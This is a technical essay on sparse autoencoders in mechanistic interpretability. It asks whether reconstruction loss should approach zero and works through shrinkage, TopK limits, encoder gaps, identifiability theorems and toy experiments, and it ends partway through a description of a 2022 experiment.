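# Should a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction loss approach zero?

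## What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do, and what the question asks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each signal as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that these directions match things the larger network represents, such as a language, a topic or a kind of punctuation. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network computes by breaking it into parts a person can understand.

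The reconstructed signal usually differs somewhat from the original. Reconstruction loss measures the difference, and training reduces it. In toy experiments in 2022, on artificial data with known features, an SAE could find the right directions with some loss left over. This cast doubt on the natural expectation that better training would reduce the loss to zero.

### Activations, features and superposition

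At every layer, a language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called the token's activation. This list is a vector with as many dimensions as the layer is wide. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small open models including Pythia-70M, in which the activations it mainly examines have 512 dimensions.

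The obvious way to read an activation is one coordinate, or neuron, at a time. This works badly, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, describe a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They therefore looked for directions in the activation space, which need not line up with any neuron, and wrote each activation as a weighted sum of them:

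$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $d_i$ is a unit vector in the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant offset. A true feature is a direction that generated the data. The experimenter chooses the true features in toy data, but their existence in a language model is a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

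A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more things than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three features in a plane. The features' directions are unit vectors $w_1, w_2, w_3$ at 120° to one another, so the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac12$, and the features' strengths are zero or positive. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation is $w_1$, and its dot products with the three directions are $1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12$. Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives $1, 0, 0$, the correct strengths of all three features, even though the plane has only two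 dimensions.

The trick depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once, because the features' directions overlap. This overlap is called interference. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the activation is $w_1 + w_2$ and the dot products are $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1$, so the same procedure finds the right features at half their strength. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active, so no procedure can tell the two cases apart.

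### The autoencoder and its loss

In the plane the directions were given. For a trained network nobody knows them, so an SAE has to learn them from the activations alone. It has a single hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation, and two maps, here in the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{pre}$$

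The first map, the encoder, takes an activation $x$ and computes a list $z$ of non-negative numbers, using ReLU to replace negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is the value of one hidden unit, or latent, and the whole list is the code for that input. The second map, the decoder, multiplies each latent's value by that latent's column of $W_{dec}$ and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. These columns are the learned directions, and together they form the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with as few as 512 latents, while the largest that Gao and colleagues trained, on activations from GPT-4, has 16 million.

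The encoder is deliberately weak. Finding the sparsest code for an activation with a given dictionary is computationally intractable in general, but iterative methods can search for a good code for each input. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these methods and chose a one-pass encoder instead, partly because it scales to billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot access, whereas the SAE's encoder resembles the model's own layers.

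The original training loss has two terms:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The reconstruction loss is the average of this term over the data. The second term is a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The question about zero concerns only the first term. The total can't reach zero while any latent is active, because the penalty is then positive.

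Countless sets of directions can reconstruct the data equally well, and training an SAE doesn't favor any one of them unless it also encourages sparsity. Researchers commonly encourage sparsity in four ways.

The L1 penalty, the second term above, stands in for the number of active latents, which researchers would like to penalise but gradient descent cannot minimise directly. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) points out that the dictionary columns need a fixed length for this to work. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking its code and lengthening its columns to compensate. The penalty also makes active latents too small, a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose one latent has exactly the right direction and its correct value is $a$. Training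 then minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. The minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$ (for $a$ larger than $\lambda/2$), which leaves a squared error of $\lambda^2/4$.

TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input, setting the rest to zero, so the main training loss consists only of reconstruction error. BatchTopK makes the same selection across a batch, which fixes the average number of active latents per input but lets the number vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Its training loss includes a penalty on the number of active latents, which controls how sparse the code is.

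### How researchers measure the result

A raw squared error is hard to interpret without a scale, so researchers usually compare it with the variance of the data, which is the error of a model that always outputs the mean activation. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the squared error to this variance. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one with the same error as the mean.

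L0, the average number of active latents per input, measures sparsity. Toy data also has a true L0, the average number of true features active per input, which can differ from the autoencoder's L0.

Neither number shows whether the dictionary's directions are the right ones. For that, experimenters who know the true features usually compute the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true feature $g$ they find the dictionary direction $d_j$ closest to it in angle, and then average over all $G$ true features:

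$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \max_j \cos(d_j, g)$$

A score of 1 means that every true feature has an exact counterpart in the dictionary. Surplus latents do not lower the score, and even a random dictionary scores well above zero, because among many random directions some will lie fairly close to any target. The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers sometimes compute the same score between two dictionaries trained from different random starting points. This tests whether the result is reproducible, which is a weaker standard than whether it is correct. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports a final score of 0.73 in one such comparison, on a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. That is 2.44 times the score of random dictionaries, which is therefore about 0.3.

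Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure that would capture all this and found none satisfactory. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but runs with hundreds of active latents and low error could score better than sparser runs, and the score did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. They ended up combining reconstruction loss with manual inspection, statistics on how often latents fire, and toy models with known features.

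### Three ways for the loss to fall

"Approach zero as training improves" can mean at least three things.

The most literal reading of the question is whether the loss approaches zero if training continues with every setting held fixed. The loss falls quickly and then levels off, which leaves the question of what makes up the remaining loss. The dictionary can keep changing even after that. In Liu's arithmetic transformer, the reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but dictionaries trained from different starting points kept becoming more similar for more than 1,000 epochs.

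A second reading holds L0 fixed and enlarges the dictionary. With more directions to choose from, the same number of active latents can fit each activation more closely. At sizes that are practical to train, only experiments can show whether the loss then approaches zero or a floor above it. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per input could reconstruct perfectly by spreading its latents densely through the space. Such a dictionary would be undesirable because it would have a separate entry for every possible activation and no structure. They also doubt that losses can be compared fairly between dictionaries of different widths, since a wider one has an easier task.

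The third reading is to weaken the sparsity constraint, which always makes zero loss possible. Take a network with 512 neurons and build an SAE by hand with 1,024 latents, two for each neuron. One carries the neuron's value when it is positive, and the other carries the size of the value when it is negative and points in the opposite direction. This SAE reconstructs every activation exactly, with up to 512 latents active, but it is useless as an explanation because its dictionary consists of the same uninterpretable neurons. Trained SAEs move toward this result as the sparsity constraint weakens. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ nears the dimension of the activation, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that at high enough L0, replacing the activations with their reconstructions barely changes the language model's predictions.

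So a loss figure can be interpreted only alongside its L0, and researchers disagree about whether any particular L0 is correct. Cunningham and colleagues varied the weight of the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bump or knee in the curve. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, but thought confirming it would take many more experiments. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 does have a correct value, and that an SAE whose L0 is too low or too high fails to separate the underlying features.

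### Two answers

One answer to the question assumes that an SAE's purpose is to find the true features. The essay *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* roughly defines these as directions in activation space that each encode one reasonably unambiguous quantity, such as the model's confidence that some concept is relevant, and that have a causal role in how the model works. Cunningham and colleagues state the aim more formally, as a dictionary that contains a direction approximately equal to each feature of the network.

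The second premise is that a dictionary can meet this standard and still leave error. The three vectors in the plane already give a case. Use the true directions as the dictionary and the dot-product procedure as the encoder. When two features are active at strength 1, the code has both at half strength, the reconstruction is half the activation, and a squared error of $\tfrac14$ remains. When all three are equally active, the error is zero and the code has missed every one of them. (In the first case the dictionary is not at fault, since a search over codes would have found the exact answer. The encoder is.)

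A limit on the number of active latents can have a worse effect, because it can give an incorrect dictionary a lower loss than the correct one. Suppose two features at right angles often occur together, each at strength 1, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. When both occur, a latent that matches one of the features leaves a squared error of 1, while a latent pointing halfway between them leaves no error. If the pair occurs together often enough, training will favour the halfway latent, which corresponds to neither feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that when L0 is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features because this improves reconstruction. If both premises hold, zero loss is the wrong test of an SAE, and in some settings a lower loss indicates a worse dictionary.

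The opposing answer is based on a different purpose, explaining what the model computes. One of Bricken and colleagues' conditions for a useful decomposition is that the features account for a significant portion of what the layer does. They conclude that the squared error should be low, since the goal is to explain the layer's function.

This argument also needs a second premise, that whatever the reconstruction omits may matter to the computation. Cunningham and colleagues read their own non-zero loss as a sign that their dictionaries fail to capture all the information in the activations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call the unexplained remainder "dark matter" and study it in its own right. It is hard to rule out from the loss alone that the remainder matters, because an ordinary SAE is trained without information about how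 later layers use an activation. Squared error measures the size of an omitted component, regardless of how much the model's output depends on it. Researchers can test whether the omissions matter by running the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation. According to this argument, though, nobody can claim to have explained the layer while the contents of the remainder are unknown, so the error has to become small.

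The two answers are partly about different goals, which Shi and colleagues treat as separate grades of claim. Identification means recovering the feature directions themselves, while functional substitution means that the model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Gao and colleagues care about both. They write that better reconstruction at a given sparsity is not the end goal, but also that an SAE with non-zero error may miss the features most relevant to the model's behaviour. There is also a factual dispute about what the remaining error contains. Someone who wants true features can tolerate error made of noise or slightly underestimated feature strengths, but would have to worry if it contained whole features missing from the dictionary.

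## What theory says about the loss of a correct dictionary

Algebra can settle part of the dispute over what the remaining error contains. If there is no noise, so that every activation is an exact sum of a few true features, and the dictionary holds the right directions, then some code reconstructs each activation perfectly. An SAE can still leave some error. The L1 penalty may pull the code away from the perfect one, the SAE may not be allowed enough active latents, the dictionary's directions may be correct but leave out some features, or the encoder may be too simple to find the code. Small cases show how much loss each of these causes. It is harder to determine whether an SAE that has reached the lowest possible loss must have found the true features.

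### Loss from the L1 penalty

Shrinkage lowers the loss-minimizing value of a latent by $\lambda/2$, even when the latent has the right direction. If the true strength is 2 and $\lambda = 1$, the correct value of 2 gives a loss of 2, all of it from the penalty. The loss is lowest at a value of 1.5, where it is 1.75, including 0.25 of squared error. More training does not remove this error, because it is part of the optimum.

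If $k$ orthogonal features are active, the problem splits into $k$ separate ones and the squared error is $k\lambda^2/4$. A feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ adds less than $\lambda^2/4$, because its best latent value is zero and its error is its own squared strength. An ordinary encoder can produce the best latent values exactly, with a bias of $-\lambda/2$ on each latent, so the error comes entirely from the penalty. For two active features whose directions have cosine $c$, the best code subtracts $\lambda/(2 + 2c)$ from each, and the squared error is $\lambda^2/(2 + 2c)$. This is $\lambda^2/2$ at right angles and $\lambda^2$ for two of the three directions at 120° in a plane.

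Rescaling the latents after training doesn't undo this shrinkage, because the penalty subtracts the same amount from each active latent rather than scaling them all by the same factor. A latent that should be 2 comes out as 1.5 and needs multiplying by 4/3, while one that should be 1 comes out as 0.5 and needs doubling. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that in trained SAEs the penalty also seems to give the encoder and decoder worse directions, which rescaling can't repair. Their gated SAE decides which latents are active separately from estimating their values, and penalises only the decision. On a one-layer language model, reconstructions from ordinary SAEs were systematically too small, increasingly so as $\lambda$ rose, while those from gated SAEs showed almost no bias.

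Shrinkage error comes from training with an L1 penalty, and TopK SAEs don't have it. Its presence also doesn't suggest that the dictionary is correct. Suppose two orthogonal features often fire together at strength 1, and the SAE has a spare latent that it can point halfway between them. On those inputs, the spare latent can replace the two correct ones. Although its direction is false, using it lowers the penalty from $2\lambda$ to $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, ignoring shrinkage, and lowers the shrinkage error from $\lambda^2/2$ to $\lambda^2/4$.

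### Too few active latents

With TopK, a correct dictionary reconstructs orthogonal features exactly as long as no input has more than $k$ of them. Suppose two orthogonal features of strength 1 each fire alone with probability 0.2, fire together with probability 0.1, and are both inactive otherwise. The SAE has two latents and may use one per input. It uses the latent with the larger dot product and sets its value to that dot product, which is the best value for a single direction.

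The true directions reconstruct perfectly except when both features fire, where they miss one of them entirely. Their expected loss is 0.10. Now tilt each latent by an angle $\theta$ towards the other feature. Features that fire alone come out slightly wrong, and pairs come out better:

$$L(\theta) = 0.4 \sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.076 at $\tan 2\theta = \tfrac12$, or about 13.3°. Tilting only one latent, by a larger angle, gives an even lower loss.

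| Latent directions | Error, first feature alone | Error, second feature alone | Error, both | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Both tilted 13.3° | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.553 | 0.076 |
| First tilted 22.5°, second true | 0.146 | 0 | 0.293 | 0.059 |

No pair of directions gives a lower loss than the last row with one active latent. Tilting helps even without a strong correlation. The two features here are close to independent, since independent features with the same frequencies would occur together 9% of the time instead of 10%. For small $\theta$ in radians, the loss is roughly $0.1 - 0.2\theta + 0.4\theta^2$. The reduction is proportional to the tilt and the increase to its square, so a small enough tilt lowers the loss, however rarely the features occur together.

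*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) states this as two theorems. Theorem F.1 covers two orthonormal features (unit length, at right angles) and an SAE with two latents, at most one active, no biases, and tied weights (the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder). If the features sometimes fire together, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes them. Theorem F.2 also assumes tied weights and no biases, but allows any number of orthonormal features, with one latent for each, and any $k$. If there is a non-zero probability that TopK selects latent $i$ while leaving out another feature $j$ that is active, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss.

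The proof tilts latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by replacing $f_i$ with $(f_i + \varepsilon f_j)/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$. Let $A$ be the event that TopK selects $i$ and leaves out an active $j$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the features' strengths. On $A$, the error in the plane of the two features is $(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, which falls at rate $2 m_i m_j$ as $\varepsilon$ leaves zero. On every other input the error changes only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Therefore

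$$\left.\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0.$$

An SAE that starts at the correct answer will drift away from it under gradient descent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say this happens when L0 is below the true L0. That is sufficient but not necessary, because the condition in F.2 applies to single inputs, while the true L0 is an average over inputs. In the two-feature example, the true L0 is 0.6, so $k = 1$ is above it, but the true directions still don't give the lowest reconstruction loss. An ordinary TopK SAE with $k$ set to the true L0 has the same problem whenever the number of active features varies between inputs. BatchTopK avoids it by letting the number of active latents vary too.

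For a language model, the doubtful assumption is orthogonality, which cannot hold when there are more features than dimensions. The lack of biases in F.2 also matters. Under F.2, any two features that co-occur in this way should mix positively. Yet in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, and features that tended not to occur together mixed with a negative sign. They attribute the sign to $\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$, but that quantity is positive whenever feature strengths are positive. A more likely explanation is that their trained SAEs had biases and used BatchTopK. Biases can absorb the average of whatever the code leaves out, so that only the correlated part of the omission tilts a latent. With BatchTopK, one feature doesn't have to displace another on the same input.

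The idea behind the proof also applies beyond TopK. With the encoder held fixed, the gradient of the reconstruction loss with respect to direction $d_i$ is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[z_i (x - \hat{x})]$. The true directions can be a stationary point only if, for each latent, the average of the error weighted by $z_i$ is zero except along $d_i$. Shrinkage generally violates this condition. When two features fire together, part of the second is missing from the reconstruction, and tilting the first latent's direction towards the second feature restores some of it. This may be why rescaling was not enough for Rajamanoharan and colleagues.

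### A dictionary with fewer latents than features

If the true features are orthogonal and the dictionary contains only some of them, the loss is at least the sum of each missing feature's firing frequency times its mean squared strength when active. One of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models has 50 features, with an average of 11 active per input. The 25 most frequent features account for 7.6 of these. An SAE with 25 latents that perfectly match those features would therefore omit an average of 3.4 active features per input from its reconstruction, regardless of its encoder or training time.

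Training may not produce those 25 perfect latents. For example, an SAE might have a single latent for the two features in the table. If the latent points at the first feature, it misses the second 30% of the time, for an average loss of 0.3. If it points halfway between them, the loss is 0.5 when one fires alone and zero when both fire, for a lower average of 0.2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this compromise feature hedging, and they saw it in the 25-latent SAEs even when L0 was right for that width. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so nobody can rule out hedging in SAEs trained on one.

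### An encoder that works in one pass

Even with enough latents, no limit on how many are active and no penalty, the encoder may not find the right code. In the example with three directions at 120°, suppose at most two features are active, at any strengths. The directions divide the plane into three sectors, and every activation lies in one of them. Decoding is easy in principle, since it only requires finding the sector and solving two equations for the strengths of the two features on its edges. If the first direction lies along the horizontal axis and the activation is $(u, v)$, the first feature's strength is $u + v/\sqrt{3}$ in the sector above the axis and $u - v/\sqrt{3}$ in the sector below it. A one-pass latent applies ReLU to a single weighted sum, so it follows one formula whenever it is on and can't match the feature's strength in both sectors.

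O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove the general case in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume $N$ features in $M < N$ dimensions, at most $K$ of them active, with $K \ge 2$ and $K \log(N/K) \le M$. They also assume the restricted isometry property, which requires any small set of directions to be close enough to orthogonal that combining them roughly preserves length. Under such conditions, compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a few measurements, guarantees that a search can find the correct code. An encoder with one linear map and a fixed nonlinearity can't always find it. Its $N$ values before the nonlinearity are computed from only $M$ numbers, so they lie in an $M$-dimensional slice of the space of codes, and a nonlinearity that acts on each value separately can't map every point of that slice to the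 correct code.

This encoder gap normally shows up in the loss. The restricted isometry property ensures that two different codes, each with at most $K$ active latents, produce different activations, so a wrong code leaves some error unless it uses extra latents to remove it. The theorem establishes that the encoder must get some sparse inputs wrong, but not how much they add to the average loss. That has to be measured by experiment, and the amount may be small if features rarely fire together. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), closing the gap requires an encoder that is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation. A deeper encoder or a search over codes can reduce this loss without changing the dictionary.

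### Does the lowest loss identify the true features?

In all these cases a correct dictionary has nonzero loss, and in several of them an incorrect dictionary has a lower loss. Zero loss would not show that a dictionary is correct, since even a dictionary made of the original neurons can reach it with enough active latents.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses an approximate loss that counts only inputs with a single active feature. This loss is zero exactly when the SAE reproduces each true feature direction when given that direction alone. With more latents than features, many SAEs meet this condition, including some whose dictionaries contain no true feature. The paper bounds the approximation's error by $n^2 C (1-S)^2$, where $n$ is the number of features, $1-S$ is the highest probability that any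 one feature fires, and $C$ is the largest loss on any input. When $1-S = 1/n$, or about one active feature per input, the bound equals $C$ and guarantees nothing, so the analysis applies only to far sparser data.

They also show how training can stall. In their example, an SAE has two latents for two features, but one latent responds to both features and the other never fires. The loss is 1 even though zero is achievable, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce it. A loss that levels off above zero can therefore occur with either a correct dictionary or a badly wrong one.

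#### Uniqueness when the fit is exact

The best case for wanting zero loss comes from theorems that combine an exact fit with a limit on the number of active latents. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every representation is an exact sum of at most $K$ of $M$ true features, which they call atoms. Feature strengths are non-negative, and the feature directions satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property, which means that no combination of up to $2K$ of them comes close to cancelling. They also assume a richness condition, which requires that for every set of $K$ features, the strengths in the data vary freely enough that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them.

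Peng and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies to any second dictionary that also fits every input exactly and satisfies the isometry condition. If it has the same size and the same $K$ as the true dictionary, it must be the true dictionary, up to the order of its entries. Any smaller dictionary that still fits exactly must use at least $2K$ directions on some input, and no dictionary of any size can fit every input exactly with fewer than $K$. The hard part of the proof is the claim about smaller dictionaries. Peng and colleagues link each true direction to the directions that rebuild it in the smaller dictionary. They show that if the smaller dictionary always used fewer than $2K$ directions, each true direction could be matched to its own separate direction in that dictionary, which is impossible because the smaller dictionary has too few. They verified the theory's results in Lean, a program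 that checks proofs.

Other papers weaken some of the conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) does not require knowing the number of features. It assumes that feature directions are nearly orthogonal and that the number of features active in each data point is capped, and it identifies the smallest set of features that accounts for the data, even when there are more features than dimensions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allows a small reconstruction error and concludes that any two trained SAEs that meet its conditions must have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes. This does not establish that the dictionary is correct. The result also requires the latents to take the values that minimise squared error given which of them are active. An L1-trained SAE violates this condition because the L1 penalty shrinks those values.

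It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models, where the exact sparse sum is still only a hypothesis. The isometry condition also becomes demanding when many features are active. A classical result of Donoho and Elad, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite, guarantees a unique sparse code for fewer than $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$ active features, where $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between two directions. With far more directions than dimensions, $\mu$ cannot fall much below one over the square root of the dimension. For Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with 2,304 dimensions, the guarantee therefore ends at about 24 active features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the right L0 for one of its layers at 200 to 250. Compressed sensing allows more active features when the directions are well spread. It requires the dimension to exceed roughly $K \log(N/K)$, where $K$ of $N$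 features are active. With 200 of a million features active, this is about 1,700, which is below 2,304. But the condition holds only up to a constant factor, so recovery is plausible but not assured.

The isometry condition also restricts which rival dictionaries the theorem covers. If a dictionary has separate entries for "red", "square" and "red square", and the last direction is the sum of the other two, the three are linearly dependent and the condition excludes the dictionary when $K$ is 2 or more. A trained SAE can still learn such a dictionary. Finally, in Theorem 1 the code can be any sparse function of the input, but a one-pass encoder generally can't achieve the exact fit the theorem assumes when features are in superposition.

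#### Right directions, wrong codes

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the one-pass encoder and reach a gloomier conclusion. Their features are independent and equally likely to be zero, overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, and the SAE has tied weights, no biases and no L1 penalty. Their Theorem 1 is that the true directions then minimise the reconstruction loss. The codes can be badly wrong all the same, and Cui and colleagues give an example each of what they call feature shrinking and feature vanishing. (Despite the name, this shrinking comes from interference and has nothing to do with the L1 penalty.)

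In the shrinking example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The encoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature was the strongest but now appears weaker than the first, even though the reconstruction is perfect. No encoder could recover the original strengths from the activation, because strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 in opposite directions add up to the same activation as 0.2 and 0.

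In the vanishing example, the three directions at 120° have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, leaving a squared error of 0.03. Equal amounts of all three directions cancel, so the activation is the same as for strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A search would have found that code, which reconstructs the activation exactly. The third feature can't be detected from the activation, so only the loss of the second is due to the encoder.

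Let $e$ be the difference between the true strengths and the code, and $W$ the matrix of true directions. When the SAE uses those directions, the squared error of its reconstruction is $\lVert We \rVert^2$, while the squared error of its code is $\lVert e \rVert^2$. Cui and colleagues' Theorem 4 gives the gap between them:

$$\lVert We \rVert^2 - \lVert e \rVert^2 = e^\top (W^\top W - I)\, e$$

The matrix in the middle contains the interference between features. In the shrinking example, $e = (0, 0.8, 0.8)$, so the code has a squared error of 1.28 even though the reconstruction has a squared error of zero.

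Theorem 1 is too strong as stated. It allows any number of latents greater than or equal to the number of features, and the loss doesn't encourage sparsity. In the example with three directions in a plane, four latents (two for each coordinate) reconstruct every activation exactly, while the true directions leave error. The proof shows only that the residual averages to zero, which doesn't establish a minimum. The two examples still hold, because they only show what the true directions produce with this encoder.

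Theorems 2 and 3 show that, as the probability that a feature is zero approaches 1, the true directions become optimal with zero loss, provided no two directions have a positive dot product. They are the only optimum when there are as many latents as features. This is because almost every non-zero input then contains a single feature, and the other latents receive zero or negative values that ReLU removes. The number of features stays fixed in this limit, so two features must almost never occur together, and making each feature rare is not enough to ensure that. If the right L0 for a language model is anywhere near 200, the model is far from meeting this condition.

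For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues propose weighting the squared error, with larger weights for coordinates that seem to carry fewer overlapping features. They use variance as a stand-in because the true overlaps are unknown. On synthetic data with low sparsity, the weighted SAE's codes were closer to the true strengths than an ordinary SAE's, though both had about the same reconstruction error on the original activations. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, weighting raised an automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average across layers. No weighting can restore strengths that have cancelled out, as in the shrinking example, but the synthetic result shows that SAEs with similar reconstruction loss can differ in how well they recover the true strengths.

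In both examples the SAE has the true directions but gets wrong how strongly the features are active and, for some, whether they are active at all. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, generalises this distinction. Recovering a feature's direction does not imply recovering its activation pattern, or the reverse. The two coincide under special conditions, such as when inputs with one active feature dominate, or when the learned directions form a regular simplex (in a plane, three directions at 120°). Outside such conditions, the sparse-reconstruction objective can itself favour merged or split features, even with unlimited data. A one-ReLU encoder then adds its own error, which depends on how well a single ReLU can approximate the rule for when the feature is active.

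The opposite mismatch, a right pattern with a wrong direction, arises when one feature implies another. Suppose "dog" fires only when "pet" does, with directions $a_d$ and $a_p$ and strengths $z_d$ and $z_p$. Peng and colleagues point out that for any $\lambda \ge 0$ (here just a number, not a penalty weight)

$$z_p a_p + z_d a_d = (z_p + \lambda z_d)\,a_p + z_d\,(a_d - \lambda a_p).$$

Both sides give the same activation with the same latents active on the same inputs, so they have the same loss and L0. On the right-hand side, though, the "dog" latent points towards dog-minus-pet. With a negative $\lambda$, the SAE can also lose the latent that fires for all pets. If the two strengths are always equal when a dog is present, setting $\lambda = -1$ switches the "pet" latent off for every dog, which lowers L0 while the loss stays at zero. The richness condition in Theorem 1 excludes such data,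 but language has many nested categories, so richness is perhaps the hardest assumption to believe. For hierarchies, Peng and colleagues' Theorem 3 guarantees only that large enough dictionaries recover when parent and child features fire, not necessarily their exact directions.

#### Recovery without zero loss

Peng and colleagues' Theorem 2 bears most directly on practice, because it concerns dictionaries with fewer entries than there are features, whose loss cannot be zero. It assumes that exactly $K$ features are active on each input, that any two features sometimes fire apart, and that strengths are smoothly spread. The dictionary has size $m$, uses the correct $K$, and has a loss within some constant factor of the best possible for that size. It then recovers both the direction and the activation pattern of feature $i$, to any chosen accuracy short of perfect, if

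$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the feature fires, $T(m)$ is the sum of these probabilities over all features beyond the $m$ most frequent, and $C$ depends on the accuracy but not on $m$. Hedging therefore does limited harm to common features when the omitted ones are rare enough in total. The guarantee is weak in numbers. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of features it covers, although Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered many more.

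On this account, the loss should approach the lowest value possible for the dictionary's size $m$, and it reaches zero only when the dictionary is large enough for every feature. As $m$ approaches the true number of features, the lowest possible loss approaches zero, so an SAE with a persistent encoder gap cannot stay within a constant factor of it.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on two text-embedding models, training SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. If small dictionaries recover common atoms, those atoms should reappear in every larger dictionary. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in all the larger ones. SAEs trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components, which depend much more on the data, shared at most 15%. Some broad features also disappeared as dictionaries grew and came back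 at the largest sizes, as the theory predicts for parents and children. Peng and colleagues retested one of these cases, letting the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest. The feature no longer disappeared, which suggests that too low an L0 was the main cause.

These results fit the theory, but the matching rule was lenient. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and a latent pointing halfway between two orthogonal features has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. A direction that persists across dictionaries could therefore still be a blend of features.

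## Toy experiments that recover the features while some loss remains

Theory shows that a correct dictionary can leave error, but not how much a trained SAE leaves in practice. Artificial data can answer that, because the experimenter can compare both the dictionary and the code with the true ones. The toy experiment that prompted the question dates from December 2022, when Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published it as Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. (Conjecture is the AI safety company where they did the work.)

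### The 2022 experiment

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and treated them as the true features. Each data point was a noiseless sum of about five features, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The firing probabilities fell exponentially from the first feature to the last, so some features fired much more often than others.

They also tried to correlate the features. They sampled from a multivariate normal distribution with a random covariance matrix, converted each coordinate to a number between 0 and 1, and used those numbers to build the firing probabilities. This correlates the probabilities but doesn't necessarily make the features fire together. If one sample fixed the probabilities for the whole data set, the features still fired independently, which made the experiment an easier test than it sounds.

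The SAE had a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and, by default, 512 latents, one for each true feature. The measure of feature recovery was mean max cosine similarity, and 512 random directions would score about 0.2.

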